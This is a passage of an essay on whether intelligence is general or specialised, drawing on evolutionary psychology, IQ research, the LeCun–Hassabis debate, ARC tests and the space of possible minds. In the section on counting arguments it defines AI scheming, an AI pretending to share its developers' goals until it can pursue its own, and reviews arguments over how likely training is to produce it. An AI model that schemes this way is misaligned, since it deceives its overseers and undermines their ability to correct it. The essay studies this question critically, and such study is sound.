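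Another experiment used only letters and numbers. A machine was supposed to print an E on the back of every card with a 6. The researchers made exceptions matter by telling participants that the machine had been making mistakes and that someone had just repaired it. They made exceptions easy to imagine by allowing only two letters, so that a mistake could only be an A. With both changes, 57 per cent of participants succeeded, compared with 38 per cent with either change alone and 5 per cent with neither.

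In all four of their experiments, between 57 and 78 per cent of participants solved the version designed to make exceptions relevant. Cosmides found similar rates for problems about exchange, but nobody in these stories was cheating on a deal. High scores on problems about exchange therefore don't require a mechanism for detecting cheats.

Sperber and colleagues also object that Cosmides compared two different tasks. Participants have to judge whether a descriptive rule is true, but they take a law for granted and look for people breaking it. A fairer comparison would use rules that say what people must do but don't involve an exchange.

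Researchers who believe in a cheat-detecting mechanism have since made comparisons of this kind. Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) argued that relevance alone can't explain several results that their theory had predicted. In 2010 Cosmides, H. Clark Barrett and Tooby kept a rule of exchange the same and varied the people who might break it. Participants were good at finding violations when somebody might break the rule on purpose and gain by it, but did worse when any violation would be accidental or bring no benefit. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Reasoning about Social Exchange* gives success rates of 65 to 85 per cent for detecting cheats and 25 per cent or less for most other rules, and denies that rules about permission generally make people look for violations.

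The 2010 experiments are the best evidence that people look for cheats in particular, but relevance could still explain some of the difference, because an accident matters less than a fraud to somebody on guard against fraud. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, showed that people could be led to choose either the usual wrong cards or the right ones for the same rule, whether they tested it as a description or as a regulation. Sperber and Girotto, in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, conclude that card choices can't reveal specialised abilities and that psychologists should give up the task, because people's choices depend largely on how they understand it. They don't deny that people have such abilities.

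### Brain damage

Brain damage can impair one ability more than another, even when the two seem alike in healthy people. *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange* (Stone, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) describes R.M., a man with extensive damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion and social life. He was given problems about exchange and problems about safety, in which people who did something dangerous had to take a precaution. Healthy people found the two kinds equally difficult, but R.M. solved 70 per cent of the safety problems and only 39 per cent of the exchange problems.

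Critics have more difficulty explaining this result than explaining the choices healthy people make. Exchange and safety problems both involve rules about what people must do, so a general difficulty with such rules should have affected R.M.'s performance on both. But he was only one patient, and his injury was large. It might have damaged something that people need more for exchange than for safety, such as the ability to think about other people's intentions.

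The case is good evidence that reasoning about exchange depends partly on brain tissue that reasoning about safety doesn't need. It doesn't show whether natural selection built that tissue for reasoning about exchange. Cosmides noted that her card experiments did not test how the ability develops in a person. Lawrence Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides later found that the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, picked the cards that could reveal a cheat about as often as Harvard students did. But people make deals in every society, so children everywhere have a chance to learn what cheating is.

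### Skills that people learn

Brain damage can destroy a learned skill just as selectively. In 1892 the neurologist Jules Dejerine described a man who had suddenly lost the ability to read. The man could still speak, recognise objects and write, but he couldn't read what he had written.

Reading cannot be an adaptation, because writing is only a little over 5,000 years old and most people's ancestors were illiterate until the last few centuries. Yet in skilled readers, a small region low on the left side of the brain responds strongly to written words. The region is in nearly the same place in different people, including readers of scripts as different as English and Chinese. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen think that learning to read takes over part of the visual system that was already good at distinguishing small shapes and had suitable connections to language areas,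 a process they call "neuronal recycling".

Two studies support this explanation. In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned only as adults. The better people could read, the more strongly the region responded to writing, and this held for the late learners too. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues reported scans of children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The pattern of connections in a child's brain at five predicted where the reading region would appear. Evolution thus seems to have determined roughly where in the brain reading develops, but people still have to learn to read.

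The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that children learn several supposed instincts from other people, as they learn to read. Her examples are imitation, language and the ability to understand what others believe and want. On her account, genes provide simpler things, such as friendliness, an interest in faces and voices, and an unusually powerful general ability to learn.

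The evidence for her view is strongest for imitation. To copy a facial expression, a baby has to match the face it sees to movements of its own face, which it can't see. Many psychologists believed that newborns could do this, but Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 babies repeatedly in their first nine weeks and found no evidence that they imitated anything. In adults, training can change the connection between seeing a movement and making it. When people watch someone's index finger move, the muscles of their own index finger normally become slightly more ready to move. Caroline Catmur and colleagues (2007) trained volunteers to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and afterwards the sight affected the little finger more.

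Language is harder for Heyes to explain. In the late 1970s, schools in Nicaragua brought together deaf children who had no shared sign language. The children developed one, and younger children who joined them made its grammar richer. They can't have learned that grammar from adults, because no adult used it. But Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) found that the first signers, even as adults, had few signs for thoughts and were poor at predicting what a person with a false belief would do. They improved after learning more of these signs. The children therefore seem to have brought something of their own to language, but people also seem to need language or conversation to become good at understanding other minds.

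### What counts as a module

Some of the dispute about specialisation comes from the word "module". Fodor's modules are fast, automatic and "encapsulated", meaning that a person's other knowledge and beliefs cannot affect them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and one line looks longer even to somebody who has just measured both.

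Fodor thought that perception and the understanding of speech were modular in this sense, but that deciding what to believe was not, because almost any piece of knowledge can be relevant to a belief. A detective might solve a murder because of something she once read about tides. Fodor therefore rejected massive modularity, the idea that modules handle thinking as well as perception, and wrote *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) to argue against Pinker's version of it.

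Evolutionary psychologists usually use "module" to mean only a mechanism with a specialised function, and such a mechanism can use information from anywhere in the mind. A mechanism for detecting cheats would have to do so, because it depends on beliefs about people's intentions. Fodor's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that encapsulated systems do all our thinking, but it has much less force against massive modularity in this looser sense.

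Fodor's criteria also don't separate inherited abilities from learned ones. If the word "red" is printed in blue ink, fluent readers are slow to name the colour of the ink because they can't help reading the word, even though they had to learn to read.

| Ability | Specialised for one kind of problem? | Operates regardless of what the person knows or wants? | Did natural selection shape it for this job? |
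|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the length of a line by eye | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of vision |
| Recognising written words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Looking for cheats | Disputed | No | Disputed |

David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argue in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (2022) that the two sides of the debate over modularity have been describing the mind at different levels, and that researchers would do better to drop the word.

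### The general factor

A different kind of evidence seems to point towards a general-purpose mind. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when one tests vocabulary and another tests rotating shapes. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and psychologists have found it in nearly every large set of tests since. They measure the pattern by correlation, which is 0 when two scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

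When all the correlations are positive, a single number for each person can summarise much of the variation in scores. Psychologists call it the general factor, or g. In the simplest case, where n tests all have the same correlation r with one another, this factor accounts for (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variation. For ten tests with correlations of 0.4, that is 46 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the tests were unrelated. In real sets of varied tests, the figure is typically 40 to 50 per cent.

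g describes how people differ, so it doesn't show that a general-purpose mechanism does almost half of the mind's work. A mechanism that worked equally well in everybody would not affect g at all. For example, nearly everyone with normal eyesight can tell a chair from a table, so this remarkable ability contributes almost nothing to differences in test scores.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor could appear even if there were no general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities that vary equally between people, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues also showed that abilities that start out unrelated become correlated if they help one another to grow, as a large vocabulary helps a child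 to learn history. Good health or good schooling could also improve many specialised mechanisms at once.

Some abilities have little to do with g. Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues (2010) tested how well twins remembered faces. Scores correlated at 0.70 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins, which suggests that genes have a large influence. Yet people who were good at remembering faces were only slightly better than others at remembering words or abstract pictures. This separation is better evidence for a specialised ability than g is for a general mechanism.

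### General intelligence in other animals

Evidence from other animals suggests that g does not depend on language or school. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed this evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) and concluded that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence in both groups. In one of these studies, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, such as finding their way through a maze and avoiding a mild shock. A single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in their performance.

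Results conflict on whether chimpanzees have a general factor. Herrmann, Call and colleagues looked for one in the chimpanzees they had compared with young children and found none. In 2014, William Hopkins and colleagues gave a similar set of tests to 99 other chimpanzees, identified a general factor, and estimated that genes accounted for about half of the variation.

Burkart and colleagues accept that a statistical factor might have causes other than intelligence. For instance, a bold mouse might do well on every task because it starts exploring sooner. They propose further tests, such as checking whether animals with high scores are also better at solving new problems.

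In a commentary published alongside the review, David Shuker, Louise Barrett and colleagues argue that such tests would not be enough. They say the review confuses a pattern in test scores with the way the mind works. In their view, g is only a statistical summary, so we can't infer from it whether a mental process is general or how it evolved.

The pattern may also be weak. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between different abilities in animals and found an average of 0.185. By the formula above, the main factor in a set of ten tests would account for about 27 per cent of the variation, well below the usual figure for humans.

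Burkart and colleagues think an animal with general intelligence would still need specialised mechanisms. They distinguish primary modules, which develop automatically and have much the same content in every member of a species, from secondary modules, which an animal acquires by learning something until it becomes automatic. A skilled reader's ability to recognise words would be a secondary module. They expect the balance between the two to vary widely among species, and they think young animals build many of their secondary modules with the help of others.

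## Is human intelligence nevertheless general?

In December 2025, two AI researchers argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that people think of themselves as general but that this is "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange.

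They were arguing about the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Sullivan (2025) explains in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* that it usually refers to AI systems as smart as humans at a wide array of tasks. The term implies that human intelligence is general, which LeCun denies. Evidence about specialised mechanisms doesn't settle whether he is right, because many narrow mechanisms could together cover a wide range of problems. The general factor in test scores doesn't settle it either, because it describes only how people differ from one another.

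### Survival skills and chess

LeCun co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which sets out his case in full. The paper argues that natural selection made humans very good at the skills they needed to survive in the physical world, such as moving, seeing and planning. People define "general" by what humans can do and conclude that humans are general, a mistake that is easy to make because nobody can perceive their own blind spots.

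Part of the evidence is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy to people but is very hard for a robot, while chess feels hard to people but is comparatively easy for a computer. Goldfeder and colleagues explain that the tasks people find most natural are the ones that mattered most for survival, which are not always the simplest.

The paradox shows that people are poor judges of how difficult a task is, not that they can do only what they evolved to do. A mind with excellent specialised mechanisms for walking and a weak general mechanism for everything else would also walk easily and struggle at chess.

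Goldfeder and colleagues take their main example from chess. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player of all time, but computers now play far better, and writing a program that can beat him is not particularly difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it. LeCun attributes this to the brain being too slow and having too little memory to explore enough possible continuations of a game.

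But someone can be bad at a task and still be able to learn it. Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would have been useless until someone reprogrammed it. The chess example shows that human performance has a low ceiling, but it is weak evidence of how many different things humans can learn.

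Goldfeder and colleagues accept that humans can quickly learn a wide range of impressive things, but they object to calling this ability general. They criticise the AI researcher François Chollet for describing human intelligence as general only "in a limited sense", which they consider a contradiction. This part of the dispute is mostly about the word "general", which need not mean unlimited. A general practitioner, for example, treats many illnesses but not all of them. Their more substantial claim is that humans adapt well only to the range of tasks they evolved to address.

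### General and universal

Hassabis's reply depends on the difference between two ideas. Universal intelligence is the name Legg and Hutter gave to a mathematical version of their definition of intelligence. They imagine testing an agent in every environment that a computer program could describe, where an environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The agent π then gets the score

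Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment, on a scale that never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. Every extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

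Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter think preferring simple explanations is part of being intelligent. Almost everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next number is 58. Both rules fit the four given numbers equally well, and people choose the simpler one.

Deep Blue would get a very low score, since it could only play chess. A crude program that recorded which actions led to rewards in which situations would score higher, because almost every environment has some regularity that such a program could use. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very highly, since much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. Nobody can check this, because no computer can calculate K exactly.

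Hassabis says that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules.

He is clearly right in the sense that a person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow any program step by step, including a chess program. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person who examined one a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its work.

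Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they doubt, people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are limited. This answer is convincing. A cheap laptop with enough added memory could also run any program, even before anyone had installed anything useful on it, so this kind of generality can't be what makes people intelligent.

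### Counting all possible problems

A rough calculation shows how tiny the share is. Imagine a panel of lamps, each on or off, and a rule that answers yes or no to every pattern of lamps. Two lamps can form four patterns, so there are 2^4, or 16, possible rules. Sixty lamps can form 2^60 patterns, or about 1.15 × 10^18, so there are 2^(2^60) possible rules.

Suppose 10^15 bits are enough to describe a brain completely, which allows about ten bits for each of its hundred trillion or so connections. There are 2^(10^15) descriptions of that length, so all the brains they describe can follow at most that many rules. For every rule that one of these brains could follow, there are more than 2^(10^18) rules that none of them could. Sixty lamps is also a very small input compared with that of a human eye, which sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres.

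The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to any finite device, including every computer. It also gives all the rules equal weight. Almost all of them have no pattern, so the only way to state one is to list nearly all of its 1.15 × 10^18 answers. Patterns are rare in any such collection. Among strings of noughts and ones of any given length, at most one in 512 has a description that is ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Being unable to learn a patternless list of this size does not make a mind worse at finding food, building a bridge or understanding the stars.

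The No Free Lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite against claims of complete generality, also gives all problems equal weight. According to the theorem, all learning methods perform equally well when we average their results over every possible problem. If the answers are yes or no, every method will be right, on average, half the time about cases it hasn't seen.

To prove this, suppose a learner has seen the right answer for every pattern of lamps except one. Exactly two rules fit everything it has seen, and they disagree about the last pattern. If the two rules are equally likely, any guess has an even chance of being right, so the learner's experience doesn't help it predict the last answer.

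Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that under this assumption, people who had seen a blue sky for a thousand years would have to think a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for any real situation, because the world is full of structure that a learner can use.

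Lattimore and Hutter prove that the theorem no longer holds if simpler rules are more likely, as they are in Legg and Hutter's formula. Some methods then do better than chance on average, although they admit that this result alone is extremely weak. They also describe a method that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples, and show that it performs well on structured problems if it has good examples to learn from.

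One illustration of the need for good examples uses the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, where the right answer is the string's first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings, which all begin with 0, will adopt the simplest rule that fits, "the answer is always 0", and be wrong about the other eight. If its examples are chosen at random, it will probably find the right rule. People also learn from an unrepresentative sample, because they meet mostly medium-sized objects moving at moderate speeds on one planet. Even a mind with a perfectly general method of learning could therefore have large blind spots.

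*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that real problems share a lot of structure. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, rearranged the numbers into pictures, and gave them to neural networks built for recognising images. The pictures showed nothing recognisable, but the networks still learned real patterns from them. They conclude that a single learner with a preference for simplicity can solve a wide range of problems. But all the data came from questions that interested people, so the experiment shows that the problems humans care about have a lot in common, not that every useful problem does.

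Goldfeder and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on counting all problems equally. A system has limited energy, so it will do better at one task by concentrating on it than by dividing its energy among many. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its designers built and trained it for that one purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues don't expect a machine that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to match the best specialist at either.

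How much a system loses by being general depends on how much its tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, although it can also worsen performance when they compete for the same resources. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning about, and neither side believes that a finite mind could be good at everything.

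### What humans have invented

Hassabis thinks the important fact about chess is that humans invented it. He finds it incredible that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could also produce science and the Boeing 747.

These achievements are the best evidence against the claim that people adapt well only to tasks they evolved to address. Our ancestors did no quantum mechanics, so natural selection cannot have favoured them for their skill at it. Pinker suggests that people think about abstract subjects by using mechanisms that evolved for objects and places. This would explain how people can think about such subjects, but it would not reduce the range of things they can do.

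They are weaker evidence that human intelligence has no important limits. Chess suits human minds because humans designed it, with a board that a player can take in at a glance and rules a child can learn in an afternoon. Similarly, people know only the science they were able to discover. If there are theories no human could think of, nobody can give an example, so we can't work out what share of the possible discoveries humans can make.

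No individual invented the 747 either. Like the Inuit techniques for living in the Arctic, it depended on knowledge accumulated over many generations. The range that impresses Hassabis belongs to people who can teach one another and keep records, and a single human with no education would have much less of it.

But people also use this shared knowledge to get around the limits of their brains. They can't sense weak electric fields, so they build instruments that can. They play chess badly, so they write programs that play it well. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence behind a chess program was in the researchers who created it, not in the program. If he is right, the computers that beat Carlsen are an example of human generality. Goldfeder and colleagues are right about how little an unaided brain can do, but they underestimate how far people can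 go beyond the problems their ancestors faced.

### Does intelligence have a single scale?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think it is a mistake to ask exactly how general humans are. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but there are enormously many kinds of goals and environments, and they see no correct way to list or weight them. For any formula that gave a mind an exact score, other equally reasonable formulas would give it a very different score.

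Suppose one system scores 9 for language and 3 for handling objects, while another scores 5 and 6. If both skills count equally, the first system has the higher total, 12 to 11. If handling objects counts double, the second has the higher total, 17 to 15. Neither weighting is wrong, so there is no fact about which system is more intelligent overall.

Legg and Hutter's formula weights environments by their simplicity rather than by what humans value, but simplicity depends partly on the programming language used to describe the environments. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of language can give almost the highest possible score to an agent most people would consider hopeless.

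Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A third system that scored 4 for language and 2 for handling objects would rank below both of the others, however much each skill counted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible standard. Their argument rules out an exact ranking of all minds, but we can still say that people can achieve a much wider range of goals than Deep Blue could.

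They also point out that human success depends heavily on familiar surroundings. Almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. We can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and we need great effort to read or do arithmetic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. Such a mistake needn't show that a program is stupid, since humans fall for optical illusions and nobody takes that as evidence that they lack general intelligence.

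For the same reason, one impressive result doesn't establish that a system has broad abilities. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four scholars at its San Diego campus concluded that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. She also mentions a Turing test, in which judges decide whether they are talking to a person or a machine. The judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. Success at conversation shows that a machine can resemble people in one respect, but its other abilities may be quite different from theirs.

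### Puzzles that need only human assumptions

Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a programmer can give a system any amount of skill by supplying enough knowledge or practice. On his account, a system is intelligent to the extent that it masters difficult new tasks with little prior knowledge and little experience. A beginner who played decent chess after 50 games would show more intelligence than a program that needed 50 million games, even if the program eventually played better.

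He also says that the mind is probably neither a set of special-purpose programs nor blank at the start, and that a fair test has to take account of what a mind starts with. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) explains that he had to state explicitly what knowledge all humans share before he could compare them with machines. His list includes simple geometry and the ideas that objects hold together and continue to exist, that some things act to reach goals, and that objects can be counted.

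Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus or ARC, uses puzzles that are supposed to require only these ideas. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule changes the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, for example.

Chollet intended ARC to measure a human-like form of intelligence. A creature that didn't divide the world into objects might fail ARC and still learn very efficiently about things that mattered to it, so failure would not show that it lacked general intelligence. Success is more informative, because it shows that a system with a different origin can do something people might have thought required a human mind.

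AI systems have now largely mastered the original puzzles. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and their score also depends on how many moves they take. Humans can solve all the games, but the leading AI systems scored under 1 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released them in March 2026. Scores at launch can soon go out of date, since the original puzzles were also very hard for AI systems at first.

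AI models' success on the original puzzles counts against the idea that only minds with a human evolutionary history can master this part of the human range. But the models still depend partly on that history, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of objects, goals and numbers. Their success is evidence that a mind can acquire human assumptions without inheriting them, but not that it would arrive at them on its own.

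The scores also give less information about efficiency than Chollet's definition requires. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects that ARC might measure only a talent for one class of abstract puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts that a system could pass its tests without having artificial general intelligence. None of the games requires a player to control a body in an unfamiliar kitchen, which most people can do easily and which, if Moravec's paradox still holds, will be much harder for machines.

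## What can be learned about all possible minds from the few we know?

To learn what all minds have in common, we can study only humans, other animals and, recently, some machines. In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed treating these as examples from a much larger set, the space of possible minds. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, explains that Sloman thought this space had many gaps, rather than a single sharp line between things with minds and things without them or a smooth scale from one to the other. Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain the differences by how each mind works.

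Sloman later paired the space of designs with a space of "niches", the sets of requirements a design might have to meet. He doesn't expect a single design to be the right one, because a design usually gains one advantage by giving up another. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) covers minds on other planets, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build.

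### A small dot on a large map

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, uses the idea to warn against generalizing about all minds. He compares the term "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck, because it covers so many different things. He imagines a map on which all humans fit into a tiny dot, since members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much in their basic design. A wider region around the dot contains beings much cleverer than us who would still be people in some sense, and most of the map contains stranger things.

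Yudkowsky then considers only minds describable in a trillion bits or fewer. There could be about 2^(10^12) of them, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has some property has as many chances to be true. He therefore advises against saying that all minds do something, or that none do. Yampolskiy estimates that about 100 billion humans have ever lived, which is roughly 2^37. Even if each human needed a separate description, humans would make up only about one in 2^999,999,999,963 of these possible minds.

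But a claim can be true of every possible mind, however many there are. There are infinitely many even numbers above 2, and none of them is prime, because 2 divides them all. Similarly, every mind that achieves goals in a wide range of environments must let perception guide its actions. Yudkowsky's warning is a good reason to distrust claims about all minds that rest only on what humans are like, but not claims that follow from what a mind has to do.

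The number of possible minds is also a poor measure of their variety. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many by imagining a mind with a favourite number, then a copy whose favourite number is one higher, and so on. The proof is valid, but if the original mind is curious and kind, all the copies could be too.

### Why the size of a space is not a probability

Minds like ours fill very little of the space of possible minds, but that alone doesn't make another mind almost certain to be unlike ours, because the odds also depend on how minds come into existence. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares arguments that only count possibilities to those that creationists make against evolution. A chain of 100 amino acids, with 20 kinds to choose from at each position, has about 10^130 possible sequences, and very few do anything useful, so a random draw would almost never produce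 a working protein. But natural selection starts with sequences that already work a little and keeps the improvements, so the number of useless sequences matters much less.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) criticises a counting argument about scheming, which is when an AI pretends to share its developers' goals until it can pursue its own. The argument is that far more goals would lead an AI to scheme than to behave honestly, so training will probably produce a schemer.

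Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. They describe an experiment in which a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair. Almost all the assignments that fit the 992 examples are wrong about nearly every other pair. If counting assignments were a good guide to what a network learns, this one would have learned only its examples, but networks trained this way do learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

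Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. If you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then a random straight line across the circle, how likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

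Suppose we draw a random line between two points on a circle and ask how likely it is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Just as this question has no answer until we specify how to draw the line, we can't say how likely a random mind is to be curious until we specify how to choose the mind.

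Some readers replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the internal settings of a network, which training adjusts. Many different settings produce the same behaviour. Suppose the settings take up 100 bits. A simple rule that needs 20 of them leaves 80 free, so 2^80 combinations of settings follow it. A complicated rule that needs 60 leaves only 40 free, so 2^40 combinations follow it. The simple rule has over a trillion times as many, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks will learn simple patterns such as addition. These readers think that most simple goals have nothing to do with human welfare, so the worry about AI goals remains.

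With this reply, counting can still be used as a method, but the conclusion now depends on which goals are simple for a particular kind of network in a particular kind of training. In an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, a program trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of the training rounds corrected this, although the number of possible goals had not changed.

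Researchers have also tested whether counting a network's possible settings predicts what it learns. According to the volume hypothesis, most settings that fit a network's examples also work well on new ones, so choosing among them at random should do about as well as ordinary training. Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that random choice did worse, at least with 32 examples or fewer. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated the results of random choice for small image-recognition networks with 30, 300 and 600 examples, and found that the advantage of ordinary training generally shrank as the number of examples grew. How well counting predicts the result therefore depends on the training method and the amount of data.

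*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* gives a biological example. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet many of the animals that evolved such intelligence have legs because natural selection favoured them. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the paper treats counts as some evidence when we know little about the process that selects among the possibilities. A critic answered that almost any way of choosing a mind would make human values rare unless somebody built them in. That is plausible for a detailed human moral code, but less so for a trait that would help almost any animal to survive.

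### Evolution as a natural experiment

We know that evolution produces minds, and convergent evolution gives some evidence about how reliably it produces particular traits. One way to test whether a problem usually leads to the same solution is to give it to several lineages that began differently, and the history of life contains many natural experiments of this kind.

In *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, Conway Morris describes the best-known case, the camera-like eyes of humans and octopuses. Both have a lens that focuses an image on a light-sensitive retina, but their last common ancestor had at most a simple eye-spot. The two retinas face opposite ways, so humans have a blind spot and octopuses don't. The eyes are probably similar because both have to form an image, and their retinas face different ways because of each lineage's history.

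Gould thought that history mattered much more than such cases suggest. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined replaying the tape of life from the distant past, and expected a second run to produce quite different animals and almost certainly nothing like humans. His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils about 508 million years old in the Canadian Rockies. He believed that the animals preserved there had many more basic body plans than animals have today, and that luck decided which of them left descendants. One survivor was *Pikaia*, a small swimmer he took to be an early relative of vertebrates. If its lineage had died out, there might have been no fish, birds or people.

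American Scientist's *Cambrian Conflict* (1998) calls this interpretation "highly contentious". Palaeontologists have since recognised many of Gould's strangest animals as relatives of living groups. Conway Morris first reconstructed *Hallucigenia* upside down, as a creature that walked on stiff spines. It turned out to be related to today's velvet worms.

Gould's view has better support from experiments in which biologists replay evolution. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. All twelve evolved to grow faster, but only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen was present, and this took more than 30,000 generations. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted that population from frozen samples of different ages. The ability evolved again more often from later samples, which suggests it depended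 on earlier mutations that the other populations happened not to have.

Conway Morris draws the opposite conclusion from the number of convergences, that something like a human was bound to evolve. A special form of photosynthesis has evolved scores of times, and sabre teeth evolved separately in cats and in relatives of marsupials. He argues that losing one lineage rarely matters, because evolution reuses whatever is available and another lineage will reach much the same result. In his view, even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs only brought the success of mammals forward by about 50 million years, because mammals were already diversifying and a cooling climate would have favoured them anyway.

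Extrapolating from eyes and teeth to intelligence like ours is a big leap. Suppose such intelligence requires ten steps. If each has a 90 per cent chance of happening in time, all ten will happen in about 35 per cent of replays of evolution. If each has a 50 per cent chance, that falls to about one replay in a thousand. Conway Morris could answer that there are many possible routes, but he would need evidence that several of them lead to intelligence like ours.

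The astronomer Charles Lineweaver thinks the drifting continents provide a test of whether minds like ours evolve readily. Australia, Madagascar and New Zealand were largely isolated for tens of millions of years, and none produced a species that built advanced technology. A supporter of Conway Morris could reply that these landmasses were too small or had too little time. Conway Morris also believes that there is a "yawning chasm" between human minds and those of other animals, and that we are alone in our galaxy. Both beliefs are hard to reconcile with the claim that minds like ours evolve readily.

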